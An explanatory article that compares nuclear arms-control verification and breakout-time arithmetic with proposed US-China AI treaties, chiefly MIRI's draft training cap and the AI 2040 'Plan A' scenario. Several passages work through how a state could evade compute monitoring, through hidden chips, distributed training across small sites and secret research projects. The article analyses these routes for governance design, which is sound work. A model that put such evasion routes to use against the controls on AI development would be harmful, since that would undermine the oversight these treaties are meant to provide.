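# Effective verification and breakout time in proposed AI treaties

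## What effective verification and breakout time mean

Effective verification is a standard for judging arms control treaties. American officials developed it during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons that neither could fully observe on the other's territory. A treaty meets the standard if a party can detect militarily significant cheating early enough to respond and deny the cheater the benefit, though smaller violations may go undetected. Breakout time is the time a state needs to get from its position under a treaty to the capability the treaty is meant to prevent.

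In the 2020s, researchers began to propose treaties that would limit the training of advanced AI, and they borrowed the ideas of effective verification and breakout time from the nuclear field. No such treaty is in force, so there is no record of how its verification would work in practice. The closest evidence is nuclear, and much of it concerns political judgment rather than monitoring technology such as satellites.

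### From "adequate" to "effective"

The dispute over inspection is about as old as nuclear diplomacy. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with its controls in place before the United States gave up its own weapons. Five days later the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the weapons first and working out how to check afterward. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter by the physicist Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), follows that disagreement through four decades. The Americans thought a promise was empty without controls, while the Soviets regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. Krass partly agrees with the Soviets, because the data that show compliance can also help to aim missiles. By 1963 the two sides were arguing over how many inspections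 a year a nuclear test ban would need.

Satellites got around some of this. A state can photograph another's territory from orbit and intercept its signals without its cooperation. Arms controllers call such sources of intelligence national technical means. The SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, relied on them to check its caps on missile launchers and bombers. Critics in the Senate objected that the United States could not be sure of catching every violation. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, answered them before the Foreign Relations Committee that July. He said the practical question was whether the United States could identify evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to mount a sufficient response. He called this "adequate" verification and set aside perfect detection as an abstract ideal. The Senate never voted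 on the treaty, because Carter asked it to delay consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Ronald Reagan's officials thought the Carter standard was too lax and preferred the word "effective." Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defined the term for the same committee in early 1988, during hearings on the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Nitze said that if the Soviets went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would detect it in time to respond effectively and so deny them the benefit of the violation.

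The definition changed less than the new adjective suggests. Both men set a threshold for the size of a violation and a deadline for detecting it. Brown required only a sufficient response, while Nitze required one that denied the cheater any benefit from the violation. The larger change was in how violations could be detected. Under SALT II, each side had only what it could observe from a distance. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors were stationed at the gate of a Soviet missile plant, and because the treaty banned a whole class of missiles, a single one in the wrong place proved a violation. Checking a numerical limit is harder because the inspector has to know the total.

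When START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, came before the Senate in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. The addition makes sense because a country could otherwise commit a series of violations that each stay below the threshold but together far exceed it.

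The test has kept roughly that form. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a treaty as effectively verifiable when the United States is confident of catching militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset any threat they create. In *New START Verification*, Thielmann (2010) judged that New START met this standard. START had allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and New START, its successor, lowered the limits to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its factory at Votkinsk, making it more likely that a satellite would record the move.

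New START also let inspectors count the warheads on an individual missile, because of an early worry about breakout. Each SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, was counted as carrying ten warheads, which made 3,080 for the whole SS-18 force. Thielmann notes that the missile could technically have lifted nearly four times as many, so a government with such missiles could in principle multiply its warheads without building a new launcher. START addressed this risk by capping heavy missiles at 154 and limiting the total weight that missiles could lift, while New START relied on the warhead inspections.

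Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to senators in July 2010 that Russia could not achieve militarily significant cheating or breakout under New START, partly because of the verification rules and partly because American forces were survivable and flexible. Whether a violation is significant therefore also depends on the forces of the country it threatens. A few hundred extra Russian warheads matter less to a country whose submarines would survive them, so that country can accept looser monitoring.

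This leaves room for bad faith. The claim that a treaty can't be verified is sometimes a technical finding, but governments also use it to decline treaties they don't want. Krass's chapter calls adequacy an essentially political concept that groups with different interests will interpret differently, and gives examples of governments that demanded inspections they expected the other side to refuse. Gerard Smith, who led the American side in the SALT I talks, wrote that Richard Nixon had told his negotiators to raise on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the condition had little chance of being accepted.

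### The test as an inequality

Brown and Nitze each packed three quantities into a sentence: how large a violation must be before it matters, how long detection takes, and how long the response takes. Put next to breakout time, they give a short piece of arithmetic:

*detection time + response time < breakout time*

Verification is effective if detection and response together take less time than breakout for every significant violation, meaning one large enough to change the balance between the parties if nobody answers it. Detection time runs from the start of the cheating until a government accepts that cheating has occurred. Response time runs from then until the response has removed the advantage. Let *D(v)*, *R(v)* and *B(v)* be the detection, response and breakout times for a method of cheating *v*, and let *s* be the smallest significant size. The condition is then *D(v) + R(v) < B(v)*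 for every *v* of size *s* or larger. Equivalently, the warning time *B(v) − D(v)*, which is the breakout time remaining after detection, must be longer than the response time.

Suppose a forbidden capability takes twelve months to reach. Inspectors need four months to find the work, governments argue over the evidence for two, and the countermeasure takes five. That adds up to eleven months, so the treaty works with one month to spare. If better technology shortens the forbidden work to nine months, the treaty fails, even though the inspectors are as good as before.

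Effective verification has to cover every route to a violation because the cheater chooses which one to use. A monitoring system that covers nine routes well and a tenth badly is about as good as its coverage of the tenth. Two broad routes recur in discussions of AI treaties. In a secret breakout, a state does hidden work while it claims to comply, and the main unknown is how long detection takes. In an open breakout, a state leaves or defies the treaty and turns its declared equipment to forbidden use. Detection is nearly instant, but the breakout time may also be short because the equipment is already running.

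The example includes two months of argument because verification requires political judgment as well as detection. The Congressional Research Service divides verification into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution, and describes evaluation as essentially political. Sensors produce ambiguous data, and analysts can reduce the ambiguity but not remove it. Leaders then have to decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation and whether the risk is acceptable. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, similarly argues that whether illegal activity can be detected is mostly a technical question, while who decides that it is illegal and what to do about it are largely political ones. He considers the response probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

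Some past arms treaties were effectively verified, and others were not. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. Such a radar is an enormous building that takes years to finish and gives little advantage until it is done, so the United States had time to complain for most of a decade, and the Soviet Union eventually dismantled it. The naval treaties between the world wars, as Thielmann recounts, gave no reliable way to check tonnage, their main secondary limit. Japan and Germany built ships well over their allowance, and the other parties lacked the resolve to enforce the limits. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification provisions at all, and the Soviet Union was soon violating it on a massive scale. Ifft writes that a leak that killed people living nearby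 exposed the illegal production of anthrax.

### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on it

Brown and Nitze gave no figures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, needed figures to decide how often to inspect a storeroom. Its standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, sets the goal of timely detection when a state diverts significant quantities of material, so it too has a size threshold and a deadline.

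A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. It includes an allowance for material lost in production. Conversion time is how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA uses conversion time to set a timeliness goal, which in practice determines how often inspectors must be able to confirm that no material is missing. The figures below come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*.

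| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, fresh | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
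| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency's thresholds and deadlines are both imperfect. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki held about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the agency's threshold, and in 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the thresholds were several times too high for a competent designer. A state holding plutonium metal might shape it into bomb parts in ten days, while the goal for detection is a month. By the agency's own figures, then, a state with the most dangerous material could finish the parts before it was detected, even without counting the time needed to respond. Governments can still debate the numbers and use them to plan inspections, but they have not agreed on an equivalent for AI.

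The best-known breakout figure comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, among them the United States and China. American officials estimated that Iran had been two to three months from breakout, and they negotiated for at least a year. To see where the year came from, it helps to know how uranium enrichment works. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of the useful isotope, uranium-235. Centrifuges raise the share, and engineers measure their effort in separative work units. Breakout time is then roughly

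*(work needed − work already done) ÷ rate of work*

Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, starting from natural uranium. The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 old centrifuges, which could each do a little under one unit a year, or a bit over 4,000 in total. It also allowed a stockpile of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent, which represents roughly 800 units of work already done. The remaining 4,200 units would take the centrifuges about a year. The official estimates also had to allow for Iran reinstalling centrifuges it had put in storage, but this rough calculation gives about the right answer.

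That year covered only the production of uranium for one weapon. It left out making the metal parts and explosives and fitting the weapon to a missile, which most estimates put at several more months or longer. The negotiators chose to measure the stage they could monitor, since weapons work can go on in small buildings, whereas a declared enrichment plant is full of inspectors and cameras. The figure also left out secret plants, which the deal addressed through separate provisions, such as monitoring of uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. Secret plants were a real concern because, as Ifft recalls, the IAEA learned of Iran's earlier undeclared enrichment only when a dissident group revealed it. Whether a year was enough depended on how fast the inspectors would notice a breakout and how fast the other powers would act.

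Breakout time also changes. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran installed faster centrifuges and stockpiled uranium at much higher enrichment. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told a House committee that the time Iran needed to produce one bomb's worth of material had fallen from about twelve months to about twelve days. Both terms of the fraction had changed, because Iran had already done more of the enrichment work and could do the rest faster.

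### Why AI proposals count computing power

An AI treaty needs something to control, as nuclear treaties control uranium, and most proposals choose computing power. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. A training run is the computation that produces or improves those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them using enormous amounts of data. Inference is the use of the finished model to get answers or actions. Both run on specialized chips. Analysts commonly convert newer and older chips into H100-equivalents, units equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

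The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training, though in practice a large run gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply, would take 10,000 H100s a little over nine months, or 100,000 of them about a month. The calculation is the same as the one for Iran, with FLOP in place of separative work and chips in place of centrifuges. A model that a state trained before the treaty and kept would correspond to the stockpile.

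Other ingredients of AI are harder to count. Training methods can be sent by email. Data can be copied, and so can a finished model, which fits on a few hard drives. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) that computing power is different because regulators can detect it, measure it, and deny it to someone, and because its supply chain is unusually concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Large data centers are also conspicuous. One with 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, which requires substations and a great deal of cooling.

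The analogy with uranium is weaker than it looks. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays at eight kilograms, but better training methods keep reducing the FLOP needed for a given level of ability. The same chips can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model within a day, and some modern training consists largely of inference, in which the model attempts a task and learns from the attempts that succeed. Chips are also small, and Ifft observes that small, easily hidden objects, such as nuclear warheads, are the hardest to find. This applies to chips in a warehouse, but large numbers of running chips are easier to find because of the power they use.

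Proposals differ mainly in how they would use the count. Some would keep training below a low cap, and others would let computing power grow under monitoring.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

By early December 2026 no government had put a limit on AI training into a treaty, and the two that matter most had only just resumed talking. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. American officials then hoped for a dedicated round of AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and for a working group of technical experts with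 authority to negotiate. Instead, AI went onto the agenda of a pre-summit trade meeting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that month that a deal between the two leaders was not hard and would be "like a one-page document." By comparison, Ifft counts 124 defined terms in the nuclear arms treaty START and 90 in its successor, New START.

The Washington summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced both using Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would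 have to tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working-level contacts.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the dialogue on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This exchange would help a future verifier, because each side would at least learn how the other measures a model, but it would create no obligation to check.

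Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week and disagreed in public about rules for AI. Trump argued that regulating it risked slowing innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of it, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Afterwards Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The commitment would be hard to verify even with goodwill, because a human who approves every machine recommendation looks much the same from outside as one who weighs them. It also concerns the use of AI and places no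 limit on training.

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department unilaterally tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities can rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said in the same interview that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Such export controls slow a rival without its consent, but they give it no reason to open its data centers to inspectors, and chips from a separate Chinese supply chain would be harder for outsiders to count.

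On November 24, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, for checking whether a country keeps a commitment about AI. The group, which includes Chinese and Western scholars, describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. The US and Chinese governments have not yet made a commitment that these approaches could check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

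## The case for a low cap on AI training

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty in fifteen articles. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt large AI training runs until developers could carry them out safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that developers are not on track to control such a system, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is too high. The halt could last decades, continuing until, for example, researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

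This view of the danger makes effective verification harder. The United States could tolerate small Russian violations of New START because its nuclear forces could survive an attack. Scher and colleagues do not expect any defense to work against a superintelligence, so under their treaty any response has to come before the forbidden training finishes. They also expect a superintelligence to kill the people who built it, which would give every government a selfish reason to comply if its leaders believed this.

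### A cap below existing models

The main rule in MIRI's proposal is a ban on new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers had passed that level by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which ban training above a set number of FLOP. MIRI's cap is the lowest, and the other three are 10^25 or 10^27.

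| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | Above 10^22 FLOP, up to the relevant ban | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Any training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Group of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and monitoring in a declared facility |

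The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, so they cap training FLOP, which can be estimated in advance. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* admits that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to build a superintelligence, and describes the cap as a gamble that 10^24 is too few with the methods available when the treaty begins. The team also chose a low number because it expected those methods to improve for another one or two years before any treaty took effect.

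Breakout time depends on how much work remains, as with Iran's uranium enrichment, and the cap limits how much of the work a state can do legally. Suppose dangerous training takes 10^26 FLOP. A state that has trained a model up to MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP has done 1 percent of the work. With 1,000 hidden H100s, it would need about three more years, using the drafters' assumptions about chip speed. If the cap were 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the state could do half the work openly and hide only the rest.

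This distance is shorter than it looks, because states would keep the models they already have. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them free to download. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to stop developers from building on these models, but a state that cheated would start from its best existing model and ignore that limit too.

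To train a model using between 10^22 FLOP and the cap, a developer would have to submit its training code and a FLOP estimate, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check the code against a list of permitted techniques, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The coalition could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. People could keep using existing models, which the drafters did not consider dangerous in 2025.

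### Registering the chips

A state could evade the cap by hiding a large stock of chips, so the draft requires governments to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. The register would list serial numbers, and owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so that nobody could write off a chip as scrap and then use it in a hidden cluster. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and the coalition could limit annual production to prevent anyone from building up spare capacity for a breakout.

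Registering chips leaves fewer available for a secret breakout, which makes the breakout slower. Gathering the chips at known sites also lets other states respond faster, because they know what to disable. Inspectors there could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. If the inspectors could not verify this, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

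The drafters also give a timetable for finding clusters, starting with the largest. Readers can compare it with the drafters' estimates of how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the cap.

| H100-equivalents in cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
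| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, registration would finish just before an unregistered cluster could reach the cap, leaving very little time to respond. A government that found a 1,000-chip cluster on day 10 would have less than two days to stop it. The schedule is tolerable only if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is still harmless, which is uncertain. The schedule also allows two years to register the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the treaty text's 120-day deadline for all of them. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips.

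### What sixteen chips can do

The 16-chip line is easier to judge with some arithmetic. At about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, sixteen H100s do 6.4 × 10^15. Then

*10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years*

Scher and colleagues estimate two years instead, because they assume a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed and expect the chips to use 50 percent of their capacity for useful work. On either estimate, one unregistered cluster is a poor way to cheat, because it would have to run for years to produce a model less capable than ones anybody could already download.

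The calculation leaves out clusters that work together. If a hundred groups of sixteen chips could cooperate perfectly, they would reach the cap in about 18 days. In practice they would lose time exchanging data, though they could reduce that loss with low-communication training, in which the groups exchange data only rarely. The draft forbids this by counting any chips networked to perform work together as a cluster. It also counts any chips linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, but almost no internet connection outside a data center is that fast. Each site would still look legal on its own, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

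The original definition of a covered cluster counted only speed, so a cheater could have filled a site with older chips that have more memory for the same speed. About fifty of Nvidia's A100s, for example, match the speed of 16 H100s but hold roughly three times as much memory, which lets each site work on a larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls this "a sort of loophole" and extends the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model of frontier size and requires five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends the results of published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. Inspectors would still have to find the sites.

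### Limits on research

Better training methods would gradually make the cap too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If dangerous training took 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began, it would fit under the cap a little over four years later. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink at the same pace, and eventually governments would be monitoring home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

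The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips, because a data center with more efficient chips is easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. An international office would decide which restricted work to ban and which to allow under monitoring, and governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work.

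One objection to a research ban is that it is much harder to verify than a chip count, because an idea may leave no physical trace. Before the draft came out, Scher (2025) called verification of the ban "one of our big question marks" in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*. He worried that the United States and China might each hold back some chips before registration and assign a few top scientists to a secret project.

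He replies that few people can do this research. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and suggests that the number critical to frontier models is in the hundreds. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work, and auditors could be stationed in former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum. MIRI's *Summary* of its papers for a 2026 machine learning conference says whistleblower protection would be easy to introduce and would require no new technology. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a government would struggle to recruit many top researchers into a secret program without anyone noticing.

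A ban has some legal precedent. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen comes up with it. Scher acknowledges that American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

The reply is fairly convincing for a large program, which would need well-known people and a lot of chips. It is weaker for a handful of researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Barnett also points out that a state which keeps inspectors out of its military data centers may keep them out of classified research, so even an innocent state could struggle to prove its innocence. Tracking human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves, and the drafters wanted a halt before that point.

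### Decisions and enforcement

The treaty's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A technical body under it would run inspections and propose rule changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the FLOP thresholds immediately for up to thirty days, though either council member could veto the change. This power would help when training methods improve suddenly, because an ordinary amendment could take years.

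A state accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the council then ordered a challenge inspection, meaning an inspection of a suspected site on request, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the order needs consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification, using national technical means and all the data the technical body collects. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious, though that would be weaker evidence than an inspection could provide.

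If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of work toward superintelligence could take "protective actions," including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. The acting state would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other parties would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A nuclear-armed state seems very unlikely to honor that promise after a strike on its territory.

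MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could use the same measures to detect and deter AI development in states that never joined. A party that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender or permanently disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

Enforcement matters most in an open breakout. A state that seized a registered data center with 100,000 H100s could pass the cap in about three hours, so even instant detection would not help much. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI, and they are optimistic that verification and a credible threat of force would be enough. They also suggest that each country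 could install switches in the other's clusters to shut them down permanently.

### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI. It would also hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and inspections might expose sensitive information. The industry is larger than those that earlier treaties restricted. In his 2025 talk, Scher put the market for ozone-depleting chemicals before the 1987 Montreal Protocol at about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of about $4 trillion.

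The drafters also concede that a government could use centralized chips and the tracking of researchers to repress its own people. They consider this risk smaller than the one on the current path, where they think ten people or fewer might control a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because the treaty would impose its surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that, to others, may never happen.

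In November 2025 the drafters judged that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They said the political will to do so did not exist, and that further advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

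## The case for monitored growth in computing power

Some researchers who fear superintelligence as much as MIRI does would still let computing power grow, as long as rival governments can watch how it is used. The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In its "Plan A" scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and hold off superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. The group puts the odds of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo from the same month.

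MIRI's draft aims to stop anyone from passing a fixed number of FLOP, while Plan A aims to keep any secret project from overtaking the declared ones. If the declared projects have hundreds of times more chips, the treaty may still work even if inspectors miss many hidden chips.

### Finding the chips

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, considers this the easy part in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Few factories make advanced AI chips, so auditors there could follow each new chip to a licensed customer.

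Inspectors would trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and look for large data centers. Alexander reports that this is expected to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that a government could declare.

Nobody has tried such a search, and the sales records have gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so the hidden share could easily be several times larger or smaller than 1.5 percent.

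Owners would then move the chips to licensed data centers, or "whitesites," that the other country's auditors could visit. Equipment there would show both governments what the chips were doing. Alexander thinks preparation would take one or two years. Kokotajlo expects the first installations to cost less than $10 billion and later ones to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of a new data center.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the same equipment could let governments read almost anything people ask an AI. Under the plan, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers with a full guarantee that nobody keeps a record. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. That would ease the privacy problem but also give a cheater more places to do research that inspectors can't read.

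Once monitoring was in place, companies could train larger models up to a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts and put huge numbers of copies to work on alignment.

### Why a secret project would fall behind

The authors assume that China will hide as many chips as it can before the count. In the branch of the scenario where it does, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In a forum discussion, the AI Futures Project compared this with about 200 million in the whole scenario at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research:

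*100 million ÷ 500,000 = 200*

Declared research would therefore have about 200 times the computing power of the secret project. The hidden chips are 0.25 percent of the 200 million. The figure of 1.5 percent is consistent with this if it refers to China's own chips, which would then number about 33 million.

By MIRI's standard, 500,000 hidden chips would be a disaster. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, they would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half and reach 10^26 in about six days. They would be tolerable under Plan A only if a secret project has to overtake the declared ones before it becomes dangerous.

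The paper's forecast is that the secret project would be slow, because AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which require chips. Alexander puts the paper's estimate at somewhere over a decade before hidden chips could produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. This baffled one forum reader, by whose count an open race would reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the deal took full effect, while the secret project would need until about 2044.

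The team's answer was mainly about chips. It estimated that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. If research slowed in proportion, a year's work would take thirty years. The scenario's figure is shorter, at about fourteen years, presumably because some published research would still help the secret project.

The secret project would also struggle to use the powerful AI systems that declared companies sell, because monitors would look for customers using them for AI research. The team's best guess is a 10 percent chance that such a project builds AI that matches top human experts undetected before 2040. That number comes from a model with no real case to test it against, and team members disagreed about it while writing.

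A government might instead try to train a frontier model by linking ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of all such devices in the world. China could hardly enlist that many devices in secret.

### Public research and new algorithms

A cheater can copy a training method far more easily than it can get another hundred million chips. Plan A therefore tries to make AI progress come mostly from adding chips, and to slow the search for better algorithms. Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters, though conversations with customers would stay private. They would have less reason to fund the search for new methods, because their competitors would immediately get any discovery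 they made.

The secret project could read the same publications and learn the findings of every declared company while publishing nothing itself. One forum participant who defended the plan estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, much of what the declared companies learn would be less useful to a small project, but the project would still gain something from it.

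Publication might also do little to discourage research. Scientists like to publish, and Google published the transformer, which let its competitors build on it. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, accepted a version of this point on a podcast. According to a comment on the forum, he said that regulation would have to supply "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown."

In the scenario's example of how regulation might work, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job from fairly little data. Chinese regulators see no problem with this, but the Americans want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping argue over the phone until Xi agrees to ban it in both countries. By then the research is public, and by the scenario's own account it would greatly help any secret project. A ban would stop only the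 declared companies from using it.

Smaller advances might never come to a president's attention. A critic in the forum imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that makes its models subtly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it contacts India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the idea. The critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather control chips because they are physical objects.

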